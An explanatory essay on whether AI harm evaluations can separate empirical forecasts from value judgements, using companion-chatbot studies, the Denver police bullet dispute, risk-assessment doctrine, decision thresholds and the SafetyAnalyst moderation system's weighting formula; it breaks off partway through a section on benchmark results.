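# Separating harm prediction from value judgements in evaluating AI systems

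## What a harm forecast is and where values could enter it

People who evaluate AI systems try to find out what harm a system could do, ideally before its developer releases it. Their conclusions inform decisions about release, safeguards and regulation, but evaluators often disagree, sometimes about what will happen and sometimes about how much it matters. One proposal is to separate these two questions. Forecasters would produce harm forecasts, which are empirical estimates of what a system's behaviour will cause, and people with different values would then weigh the estimated outcomes for themselves. Whether this works depends on how much value judgements have already shaped a forecast by the time the forecaster assigns a probability.

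### A companion chatbot

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot that holds long conversations every night with lonely people. The case is realistic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, of whom 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year and 4% did so daily. What might an evaluator try to forecast about the new chatbot?

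A harm forecast for a chatbot could predict how many hours a week users will spend with other people, or how they will score on a loneliness questionnaire after six months. There is some evidence on both. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. On average, loneliness and socialising with real people both fell slightly. Participants who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers point out that the average changes could reflect holidays or the season, because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The result for heavy users is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk.

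Trials with a comparison group found less. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia news item, describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. Students who texted a randomly paired fellow student reported lower loneliness afterwards, while those who talked to a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. None of these trials ran for close to six months, so a six-month forecast has to extrapolate well beyond them.

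A third candidate is psychiatric hospital admissions, where the evidence is even thinner. Researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026) for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made matters worse for 38 of them, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. That is a reason to take the outcome seriously, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, or how many users did well and never mentioned it to a clinician.

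Suppose better studies fill all these gaps and confirm that the average result of Fang and colleagues is real and lasting, so that users feel less lonely and see fewer people. Ana, an evaluator, thinks the chatbot hasn't harmed them, because loneliness was the problem and there is now less of it. Her colleague Ben thinks the company of other people is worth having for its own sake, so these users have lost something even if they are content without it. A trial ten times the size wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether seeing fewer people is bad in itself.

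### Four questions under one label

Evaluators often reduce all this to a label, calling the model or one of its replies "safe" or "harmful". Such a label combines judgements about what will happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether it is acceptable given the alternatives and who agreed to what. People can judge how bad an outcome is separately from whether it is acceptable. Ben might think the loss of human company bad and still accept the product, because adults may choose how to spend their evenings. Somebody else might object to a machine that simulates friendship for profit even if every user were better off.

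It is therefore hard to tell why raters disagree about a label. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the replies that fell short of its "desired behavior" by 65–80%. That figure measures replies against a standard that OpenAI chose and doesn't estimate what later happened to the people who received them. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, noted that the experts who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The clinicians who disagreed may have expected a given reply to have different consequences for the patient, or they may have expected the same consequences and ranked them differently, for example by putting a patient's independence above his comfort. Agreement rates can't distinguish these cases. More evidence might resolve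 a dispute about consequences but would do little for a dispute about rankings.

Labels on single replies can also miss gradual harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that can develop over days or weeks even when no message is overtly unsafe. An evaluator could mark every reply of the companion chatbot as safe without knowing whether its users will stop seeing their friends.

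Numerical measures don't automatically do better. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined 21 measures that researchers use to test hiring software for unfairness between groups. Only one yields a probability. The other twenty give the size of a disparity but not how likely a disparity of that size is. Of the 28 published results the team checked, 21 came with no estimate of variability. Someone also still has to judge how bad a disparity of a given size is.

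### The parts of a forecast

Pulling the four questions apart takes some vocabulary. A *forecast* is a probability assigned to a stated outcome by a stated date. "Companion chatbots are bad for lonely people" is not a forecast. "There is a 40% chance that, six months after release, users will on average spend at least two hours a week less with other people than similar non-users do" is one, since it has a number, an outcome and a date. (It is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes that the company goes ahead with the release.)

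A forecast needs an *outcome description*, a statement of what would happen, worded so that people with different values could agree on whether it did. Ana and Ben can agree on whether users lost two hours a week, but not on whether users "withdrew unhealthily", because they disagree about what is unhealthy. A *value judgement* is a claim about what is good, bad, permissible or more important than something else. A *value weight* is such a judgement turned into a number for how much an outcome counts, for or against, in a decision.

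A forecast also needs a *resolution criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the outcome occurred. Studies of loneliness, for example, measure it in different ways. Guingrich and Graziano added up answers to a 20-item questionnaire, whereas Fang and colleagues used an eight-item one and reported scores from 1 to 4. Kirk and colleagues also used eight items, but combined them with questions about social connectedness into a single score for "social health". A forecast that "loneliness will fall" could come true on one of these measures but not another.

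Wilson and colleagues show how much the choice of criterion can change a result. They used a language model's rankings of equally qualified job applicants to compare how often white men and Black men reached the top 50. A common rule of thumb in employment law treats an outcome as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the other's. By that rule, about 55% of the screenings were discriminatory. The team also derived a cut-off of about 67% from a test of statistical significance, and by that cut-off about 21% of the same screenings were discriminatory.

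Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as a gap in knowledge that further research might narrow, which seems at most half right. Research could show how a given disparity affects people's careers, but studying more résumés would not show how large a disparity has to be before it counts as wrongful. The natural response for a defender of separation is to drop the word "discrimination" and forecast the ratio itself, leaving each reader to apply a cut-off. Whether that response always works is one of the main points in dispute.

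*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred outcomes a 40% chance is well calibrated at that level if about forty of them occur. A single outcome is not enough to judge calibration, so if users of the companion chatbot do spend two fewer hours a week with other people, that neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 40%.

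### Probability times value

A standard way to put forecasts and value weights back together is the expected-value formula. For an action *a*, such as releasing the chatbot, and a list of possible outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur:

$$EV(a) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid a) \times V(o_i)$$

Here $P(o_i \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ if someone takes action $a$, and $V(o_i)$ is the value weight of that outcome. One multiplies the two for each outcome and adds the results. Values enter openly through $V$, while $P$ is supposed to be empirical.

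The following invented numbers illustrate the division between forecasts and values. Ana and Ben accept the same four probabilities, and both assign a value of zero to not releasing.

| Six months after release, the typical user is… | Probability | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| less lonely, and sees people as much as before | 0.30 | +10 | +10 |
| less lonely, and sees people less | 0.40 | +10 | −10 |
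| no less lonely, and sees people as much as before | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| no less lonely, and sees people less | 0.10 | 0 | −20 |

Ana's total is 3 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 7, so she favours release. Ben's is 3 − 4 + 0 − 2 = −3, so he opposes it. They agree on the facts. Suppose a new trial showed that most users who become less lonely keep up their friendships, so that the first two probabilities became 0.60 and 0.10. Ben's total would rise to 3 and he would favour release, while Ana's total would stay at 7.

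The formula leaves out objections that don't depend on outcomes, such as the view that simulated friendship is wrong in itself. The table also describes a typical user, who may not exist. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) quotes Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University, first author of a paper on AI companions and social inequality, who thinks that "beneficial or harmful" is the wrong question and that researchers should ask "who benefits, who bears the risks". The answer may vary between users. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) covers a Stanford study of over 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Heavy use was associated with poor well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in, though this is again a correlation, and unhappy people may simply use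 the service more. A forecaster can give separate probabilities for isolated and well-connected users, but somebody must first decide which groups deserve their own rows in the table.

Values can also enter through the name of a statistic. In the main experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked for four weeks to versions of a model that the team had made warmer or colder. The warmer versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, but they made more people grow sadder at the end of conversations while liking the chatbot less. The team reported this as a "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology: for every 23 people who talked to a warm version rather than a cold one, one more person would show the pattern. Another team could check the estimate of 23, but calling the pattern a harm when people's measured health did not suffer is a further claim, which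 Ana might well reject.

### Facts, values and three different claims

The formula rests on the fact–value distinction. Statements of fact describe how things are, and observation can count for or against them. Statements of value concern what is good or what someone ought to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume questioned how statements of value could be derived from statements of fact. For example, "users see their friends two hours less each week" implies nothing about whether the company should withdraw the chatbot until someone adds a premise about what those hours are worth. The German sociologist Max Weber drew a similar line for the social sciences in *Science as a Vocation* (1917). Most philosophers today accept some version of the distinction, although Hilary Putnam, among others, denied that it is as sharp as Hume supposed. Even if facts alone don't entail values,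 people may still have to rely on values to establish the facts.

People often confuse the claim that forecasters *can* arrive at their probabilities without making value judgements with the claim that they *should*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* observes that critics have attacked the ideal of objectivity both as unattainable and as undesirable. Either criticism could be right without the other. A forecaster might be able to ignore the harm people would suffer if a system were wrongly judged safe, and be wrong to do so. Complete neutrality might also be unattainable but still worth aiming for, as it is for a judge.

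The third claim is that people with different values *would agree* on the forecasts once they kept their values out of them. This doesn't follow from the other two claims. Two fully neutral forecasters could disagree about the companion chatbot because one trusts the null result of Guingrich and Graziano and the other takes the correlation among heavy users more seriously. Agreement doesn't prove neutrality either, since forecasters who agree may just share the same values. Only the third claim is straightforwardly empirical, because we can test it by asking people with different values for probabilities and comparing their answers.

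Defenders of separation hold that forecasters should report probabilities and let others weigh the harms. Some critics reply that forecasters must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this decision depends on which mistakes would be worse. Other critics object that "harm" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so a forecast of harm already contains a value judgement. Those who take an intermediate view accept that forecasts need some value judgements, but want people to settle them openly before forecasting begins.

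## The case for separation: forecasters estimate outcomes, others weigh them

Defenders of separation often start by complaining that when a dispute mixes facts with values, officials argue about technical matters they don't understand, and technical experts settle policy questions that nobody appointed them to settle. The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who worked on such disputes for decades, wanted each group to return to its own job. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) sets out the division of labour as Hammond's collaborator Leonard Adelman described it in 1988. Policy-makers should make the value judgements and technical experts the factual ones. Adelman thought people should then combine the two into a decision by explicit calculation, so that everyone can see what the values and estimates jointly imply.

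Another argument for separation is that it could make evaluations more accurate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), claims that experts are much better at picking out and scoring the relevant information than at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors scored features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the doctors' scores for the features did.

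An evaluator who calls a chatbot "unsafe" is giving an overall rating of this kind, which may be less useful than the observations behind it. The analogy is limited, though, because the doctors' ratings could be checked against survival time, and no comparable measure would show whether Ana or Ben has put the correct weight on the company of friends.

### The Denver police bullets

Hammond and Adelman tried the approach on a public controversy. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullet because, it said, a person hit by one could too often shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which supporters said flattened on impact, making it better at stopping people and less likely to pass through them or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others replied that hollow points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets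 and caused far worse injuries. The city held hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

Police forces elsewhere in the United States were having the same argument. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, the summary report of a 1970s federal study, describes how opponents of the new bullets pointed out that international rules barred them from warfare. Others answered that the rules allowed only fully jacketed bullets, so the traditional police bullet broke them too. If so, calling the new bullets "outlawed" was no reason to prefer the old one. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice, which published the study, planned a fuller report comparing how well cartridges incapacitated people, how far they penetrated common materials and how much they endangered bystanders.

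Hammond and Adelman reported what they did in Denver in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), and Dawes gives a detailed account of it. They noticed that everybody was arguing for or against particular bullets, which ran together the question of what a police bullet should achieve with the question of what each bullet does. So they first asked the policy-makers what mattered to them. Three dimensions emerged:

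- stopping effectiveness, meaning the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire;
- the probability of serious injury;
- the probability of harm to bystanders.

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension. They did not have to decide which one the police should carry.

The experts' ratings changed the dispute by undercutting the natural assumption that a bullet which stops people better must also hurt them more. Serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated in the ratings, because both depend heavily on how deeply a bullet penetrates. But stopping effectiveness depended more on the width of the entry wound, so a bullet that makes a wide, shallow wound could protect the officer better while doing less damage to everyone else.

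To choose a bullet, somebody still had to weigh the dimensions against each other, and here the policy-makers got stuck. They could not agree on the weights. Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting all three equally, which in outline gives each bullet *b* a score of

$$\text{score}(b) = \tfrac{1}{3}S_b - \tfrac{1}{3}I_b - \tfrac{1}{3}H_b$$

where $S_b$, $I_b$ and $H_b$ are its ratings for stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. (The ratings have to be on a common scale first. Dawes points out that adding up numbers from different scales would be nonsensical.) The calculation picked out a bullet with more stopping effectiveness than the old standard bullet, a lower risk of injury and a lower risk to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow point the chief had recommended. The City Council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted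 it.

The equal weights were less neutral than they look. Injury and harm to bystanders were nearly the same dimension, so counting them separately put about two-thirds of the total weight on harm and one-third on stopping effectiveness. If the policy-makers had listed "harm to people" as a single item, equal weights would have put half the total on each.

The new bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so anyone who cared about them had reason to prefer it, whatever weights they used. The weights did matter for choosing among the best candidates. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, which means that no other bullet matched or beat them on both stopping effectiveness and harm. Any set of weights would have picked one of these eight, but among them, more stopping effectiveness always meant more harm.

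Dawes's argument that the exact weights rarely matter much in prediction does not vindicate the equal weights in Denver. As he says, his result seems to hold as long as the things being added are not negatively correlated. Along a Pareto frontier they must be negatively correlated, because every gain on one count is a loss on the other. The equal weights were a compromise that people could accept, and statistics can't show that it was the right one.

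Denver was a favourable case because there happened to be a bullet that both camps could prefer to the one in use. Separating the dimensions made it possible to find that bullet. Dhami and Mumpower describe the case much as Dawes does, but both accounts rely on what Hammond and Adelman reported about their own work. Neither account compares the experts' ratings with what happened in later shootings. The case is good evidence that separation can end a dispute, but it is no evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

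Laboratory experiments from Hammond's school, described by Dhami and Mumpower, give another reason to write the weights down. Researchers paired people who judged the same cases by conflicting rules and asked them to agree on joint answers. Over many trials the partners' rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing, more because each applied the new rule inconsistently than because their rules still differed. These tasks had correct answers, so the finding may not carry over to values. But it suggests that two evaluators who keep rejecting each other's verdicts could have similar values and be applying them inconsistently, which neither would notice until they wrote their weights down as numbers.

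### Getting hostile experts to make testable claims

The ballistics experts in Denver only had to give ratings on dimensions that someone else had chosen. The sociologist Allan Mazur wanted to know whether experts who distrusted one another could even agree on what the factual questions were. He describes his attempt to find out in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a chapter written with Marino and Becker and adapted from their 1979 article.

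Mazur argues that separating facts from values only requires removing the blatant value judgements. This is his reply to critics who object that complete separation is impossible. Values that all the contending parties share can stay, and so can values too subtle to affect a practical decision. For example, a government considering a nuclear power plant can ask how many cancers a year the radiation will cause, and ask separately how many cancers people should accept in exchange for the electricity.

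Mazur thinks the bigger problem is that people in a dispute word their factual claims so that no evidence could count against them. One scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft proposed the claim that their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which would be true if there were any reduction at all. Precise wording can also mislead. If the claim is that radiation "significantly" increases colon cancer, in the statistical sense, a study that narrowly misses the conventional cut-off counts against it, even though the result would suggest that radiation does cause cancer.

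Mazur was interested in a proposed "science court", in which experts would argue a disputed factual question before a panel of scientific judges. A referee would first have to get each side to write down its factual claims in a form the judges could assess. To test whether this was possible, Mazur acted as referee in a controversy over high-voltage transmission lines in New York State and Minnesota. In Minnesota, protesters had clashed with national guardsmen. The leading technical critics of the lines were Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a Veterans Administration hospital in Syracuse and became Mazur's co-authors only after the exercise. The other side consisted of four experts who had argued that the lines' electromagnetic fields were not hazardous.

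In their first list, the critics claimed that fields of this type can cause biological effects in people, that the lines are likely to cause such effects, and that nobody can show that any such effect is harmless. The experts on the other side reasonably complained that these claims were untestable. "Biological effects" covers almost anything, "likely" has no cut-off, and they could refute "can" only by proving that no effect exists.

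In their revised list, Marino and Becker claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, the working of the nervous and cardiovascular systems, and psychological behaviour. They named measures for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. Two of the opposing experts now found the claims specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought them almost impossible to judge, and asked for the exact strength of the field and a complete list of measures. The fourth did not comment.

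The exchange also immediately settled one disagreement. Marino and Becker believed that one of their opponents thought low-intensity fields could not produce biological effects at all, but he told Mazur that he did not believe this. The two sides had been arguing since 1974 with almost no direct contact.

The revised claims are close to forecasts. They include no probabilities, and "differ" leaves open the direction and size of the difference. But researchers could find the claims wrong by comparing exposed and unexposed people, without deciding whether anybody should build the lines.

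Mazur considered the exercise largely successful, but he could not get the experts to the next stage because those who thought the lines safe refused to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and some worried that a public hearing would lend Marino credibility he didn't deserve. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that a science court's report would probably not change the minds of people already involved in the dispute. He still thought the report worth producing, because people who have not yet taken a side may do so once a credible panel reports on the facts. His hope is more modest than Hammond's. It suggests that a good forecast about a chatbot would be useful to regulators and parents even if the company and its fiercest critics ignored it.

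### Dividing the work between institutions

The best-known official statement of the separation is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a US National Research Council report on how agencies should regulate hazards such as toxic chemicals. The report distinguishes risk assessment, which estimates the harm that exposure to a hazard will do, from risk management, which chooses how to respond, given costs, politics and public concerns. One worry behind the report was that officials might adjust a risk estimate to suit a decision they had already made. Separating the two activities clearly makes such adjustments easier to catch.

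The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which can be applied fairly easily to the companion chatbot. The first, hazard identification, is to determine whether talking to the chatbot can cause people to see less of their friends. The second, dose-response assessment, is to estimate how the effect changes with hours of use. The correlation that Fang and colleagues found among heavy users is relevant to this step. The third, exposure assessment, is to estimate how many people will use the chatbot and for how long. The fourth, risk characterisation, is to combine these answers into an estimate of how many users will see less of their friends, and how much less. Risk management begins only after these steps, with the question of whether to restrict the product.

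The committee conceded that the division was not perfectly clean, because assessors constantly face choices that the science cannot settle, such as whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals as a sign of cancer risk, or how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. It wanted agencies to adopt written guidelines for these choices. It also advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation, partly because assessors and regulators need to talk to each other. The Council's later report, *Understanding Risk* (1996), loosened the division. Others, including Brian MacGillivray, have since defended value-neutral risk assessment.

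Ashford (1988), in *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, approaches the problem of separating facts from values by asking how much evidence is enough to trigger regulatory action. A defender of separation can agree that this is the central question but argue that regulators, not assessors, should answer it. Assessors report how probable the harm is, and regulators decide whether that probability is high enough to justify action.

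The economist Robin Hanson proposes a much more radical division in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and betting markets would determine which policies would raise it. Representatives could include whatever they care about in the measure, such as leisure or the state of the environment, but they would no longer vote on whether a given policy works.

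The mechanism relies on bets that are off if a condition fails. Suppose the welfare measure runs from 0 to 100, and a contract pays one cent for each point the country scores ten years from now. Traders buy and sell the contract in two separate markets. In one, the trades stand only if the government adopts the policy, and otherwise everybody gets their money back. In the other, the trades stand only if the government rejects it. If the contract sells for 62 cents in the adoption market and 60 cents in the rejection market, traders collectively expect the policy to raise welfare by two points, and the government adopts it. Anyone who thinks 62 is too high can try to profit by selling. (A price of this kind can also reflect whatever led the government to act, which makes it an imperfect guide to what the policy causes.)

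Hanson's scheme separates forecasts from values more sharply than Denver did. Nobody has to choose the experts, because anyone willing to risk money can trade. A trader who thinks the welfare measure is foolish still makes money only by predicting it correctly. But the scheme needs a single measure for the whole country, so people who lose the vote on values must accept the winners' weights. With published harm forecasts, Ana and Ben can each apply their own weights to the same probabilities. A regulator who must make one decision for everybody still faces the same problem as Hanson's legislature.

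### The decision threshold

The Denver police needed a bullet, so the council only had to decide which was best. Dawes makes a similar point in reply to Remus and Jenicke, who had objected that his way of judging prediction rules ignored how bad different mistakes are. He says most social choices are about picking the best of several options, and a good ranking is enough for that. But a company deciding whether to release an AI system can often choose to release nothing, so somebody has to compare how bad a harmful release would be with how good a harmless one would be.

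Take one harm with a clear outcome description, say that criminals use the system within a year of release in a cyberattack that closes a hospital's emergency department for more than a day. Let *p* be the forecast probability of this if the company releases the system. Let *B* be the benefit of release when the harm does not follow, and *L* the loss when it does, with not releasing set at zero. The expected value of release is then

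$$EV(\text{release}) = (1-p)B - pL$$

Release is the better choice when this is above zero, that is, when $(1-p)B > pL$. Adding $pB$ to both sides gives $B > p(B+L)$, and dividing by $B+L$ gives

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability of the bad outcome above which acting is not worthwhile under a given set of value weights. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit. Doctors have used a formula of the same form since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived one for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease.

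Suppose two groups have to decide about the release. The cautious group thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The permissive group thinks the loss would be 9 times as large, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The table gives each group's expected value of release, in units of *B*, at three possible forecasts.

| Forecast probability of harm | Cautious group (threshold 1%) | Permissive group (threshold 10%) | Result |
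|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +0.70 | +0.97 | both release |
| 4% | −3.00 | +0.60 | they disagree |
| 20% | −19.00 | −1.00 | both withhold |

At 0.3%, both groups favour release, although they still differ elevenfold over how bad the harm would be. At 20%, both want to withhold the system. They don't need to resolve their difference in values in either case. Their values lead them to different decisions only at 4%, and because they share the forecast, they know that they disagree only about values.

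Separating forecasts from value judgements also shows when more research would help. If the forecast is 4%, a study that moved it to 2% or 8% would change neither group's decision. A study that might bring it below 1% could change the cautious group's decision, and one that might push it above 10% could change the permissive group's. Forecasters who disagree may not need to resolve their differences either. If one expects 2% and another 8%, each group would make the same decision whichever forecaster is right.

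Without a shared forecast, the groups' verdicts are hard to interpret. Suppose the cautious group privately expects a 0.5% chance of harm and the permissive group expects 5%. Both favour release, so they appear to agree, but they disagree about both the risk and its seriousness. Dhami and Mumpower call a similar situation "false agreement", in which people reach similar judgements by different policies. If the permissive group instead expects 15%, it will oppose release while the cautious group supports it, and an outsider who saw only the verdicts would mistake the permissive group for the cautious one. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992) argues more generally that when people fail to deal with uncertainty by explicit methods, they fail to separate fact from value, which leads to unnecessary dispute.

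One can work out from a group's decisions how it weighs a harm against a benefit. This may seem less artificial than asking people whether a closed emergency department is 9 or 99 times as bad as the release is good. If a group would release a system at a forecast of 0.5% and withhold it at 2%, it is treating the loss as between 49 and 199 times the benefit, even if it has never thought about the number. A company that withholds one system at 2% and releases another at 4%, when the potential benefits and harms are similar, needs to explain why.

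### What the threshold leaves out

The formula covers one harm, and real systems can cause many. With several harms it is not enough to check each probability against its own threshold. Suppose a release could lead to a harm 9 times as large as the benefit, with a probability of 4%, or to a different harm 99 times as large, with a probability of 0.8%. (To keep the sum simple, at most one of them can happen.) Each probability is below the threshold for its own harm. But the expected value of release, again in units of *B*, is

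$$0.952 - 0.04 \times 9 - 0.008 \times 99 = -0.20$$

so the system should stay unreleased. This is a problem for the simple threshold and not for separation as such, because the expected-value formula can handle any number of outcomes. It does need a weight for every one of them, however, and in Denver the policy-makers could not agree on weights for three.

The distribution of harm is harder to deal with. In his 1996 book *Human Judgment and Social Policy*, which Dhami and Mumpower discuss, Hammond argued that people deciding under uncertainty will sometimes be too permissive and sometimes too strict, and that these mistakes favour one group over another. He called the resulting injustice unavoidable. A single probability of harm doesn't show who bears it. In Denver, the experts rated how likely a bullet was to injure somebody seriously, but their ratings couldn't show whom the police would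 shoot, which may well have mattered to the minority groups who opposed the hollow point. Separate forecasts for each group would show who bears the risk. Somebody would still have to judge whether a risk to people who gain nothing from the system should count for more than the same risk to its paying customers. *B* and *L* don't account for that value judgement unless somebody builds it into the weights.

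Some people reject the weighing altogether. Someone who believes that a company has no right to expose strangers to a serious risk without their consent thinks that the benefit is the wrong kind of reason, not that it is too small compared with the loss. If we represented her view by making *L* infinite, the threshold would fall to zero and she would have to oppose any release with the slightest chance of harm, a position few people hold. She might still want a forecast, for example of how likely the system is to harm people who never agreed to use it, but she wouldn't trade that probability off against the benefits.

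In the transmission line dispute that Mazur describes, some farmers did not want to sell their land, and the power companies were using the law to force them. Mazur treats their objection, which was about property rights, as quite separate from the scientific question of whether the lines were dangerous. A forecast that the lines would harm nobody's health would not have answered that objection.

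## AI safety systems built on the separation

In Denver, experts rated the bullets and policy-makers accepted a set of weights. Some AI researchers want a machine to do the experts' part by estimating what an AI system's behaviour would lead to, while people decide how much each result matters. SafetyAnalyst, an open-source program, lists many possible effects of a chatbot's reply and lets users weight them. In a more theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, people define a single harmful event and a machine estimates its probability.

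### Listing effects, then weighing them

Moderation software screens requests to a chatbot and flags those the chatbot should refuse. Most of these programs are language models trained on requests labelled harmful or harmless, and they label new requests the same way. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system that first predicts consequences, then weighs them in a separate step.

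The program starts by supposing that a chatbot complies with the user's request. A language model then lists the people and groups whom the reply might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It gives every effect three labels:

- likelihood, which is low (below 30%), medium (30–70%) or high (above 70%);
- extent, which is minor, significant, substantial or major;
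- immediacy, which is either immediate or downstream.

One published example is a question about what set off the Rwandan genocide. The people affected include the user, survivors and their families, and historians. The user has a low chance of brief distress and a high chance of gaining accurate information.

To build the system, Li and colleagues had five large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce such lists for 18,901 requests. The lists contained 18.5 million stakeholders, actions, effects and labels in total. Most of the requests came from WildJailbreak, a synthetic collection of harmful and harmless requests. The team then trained two copies of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate the lists, one for harms and the other for benefits. The training data also included 13,838 requests in disguised wording, each paired with the list for its plain version,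 to train the small models to treat both versions the same way.

Nothing so far amounts to a verdict. That comes from a separate formula:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{stakeholders}} \; \sum_{\text{actions}} \; \sum_{\text{effects}} \gamma \times W_{\text{action}} \times W_{\text{likelihood}} \times W_{\text{extent}} \times W_{\text{immediacy}}$$

Each effect adds the product of its weights to the score. For a harm, $W_{\text{action}}$ depends on which of 16 categories the action belongs to, such as deception or self-harm. For a benefit, it is −1, so benefits lower the score. The weight $\gamma$ shrinks their contribution if the program's users care less about benefits than about harms. If the score is above zero, the program classifies the request as unsafe. There are 28 adjustable weights: 16 for the categories of action, five for the likelihood and extent of harms, five for the likelihood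 and extent of benefits, one for downstream effects and one for benefits as a whole.

This is close to the expected-value formula with the sign reversed. The likelihood weight corresponds to the probability, and the other weights together correspond to the value weight.

### The companion chatbot under two sets of weights

The released program judges single requests, but Li and colleagues intend the method for AI behaviour in general, so we can apply it to the companion chatbot, using invented numbers. In the table that Ana and Ben accepted, the typical user had a 70% chance of becoming less lonely and a 50% chance of seeing people less. Both probabilities count as "medium". Suppose the language model rates both effects as significant. It classifies the relief from loneliness as immediate and the loss of company as a downstream result of manipulation, because the chatbot coaxes people to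 stay and talk. Ana and Ben each belong to a community that has chosen its own weights.

| | Ana's community | Ben's community |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on manipulation | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Weight on medium likelihood | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weight on significant extent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on downstream effects | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight on benefits as a whole | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Harm: sees people less | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
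| Benefit: less lonely | −(0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5) = −0.24 | −(0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5) = −0.09 |
| Score | −0.12 (safe) | +0.15 (unsafe) |

The two communities use the same list of effects but reach opposite verdicts, and anyone can see which weights cause the difference, as a defender of separation would hope.

The weights don't capture Ana and Ben's disagreement about whether seeing fewer people is bad in itself, because none of the 28 weights is specific to one type of effect. Ana thinks the loss of company should count for nothing, but every weight that applies to it also applies to other harms. If she sets the weight on manipulation to zero, for example, the program will also ignore the savings that a manipulative swindler takes from his victims. If Ben raises any weight to make the loss of company count for more, other harms will count for more too. Li and colleagues sometimes write as if there were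 weights for types of effect, suggesting, for example, that a business could raise the weight on financial loss. Such a weight would be easy to add, but the formula they published and tested doesn't have one.

The likelihood labels also discard much of the forecast, including the differences that matter most for serious but improbable harms. A 31% chance and a 69% chance get the same label. The three forecasts for the hospital cyberattack (0.3%, 4% and 20%) are all labelled "low", even though they led the cautious and permissive groups to three different combinations of decisions.

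### How well the scores match existing labels

Li and colleagues set the weights using 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, without asking any community for its own weights. A computer adjusted the weights, each between 0 and 1, until the scores best matched the labels. They then tested the program with these weights on about 17,000 requests from public benchmarks. They report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged requests that were harmful with the share of harmful requests that the program flagged.

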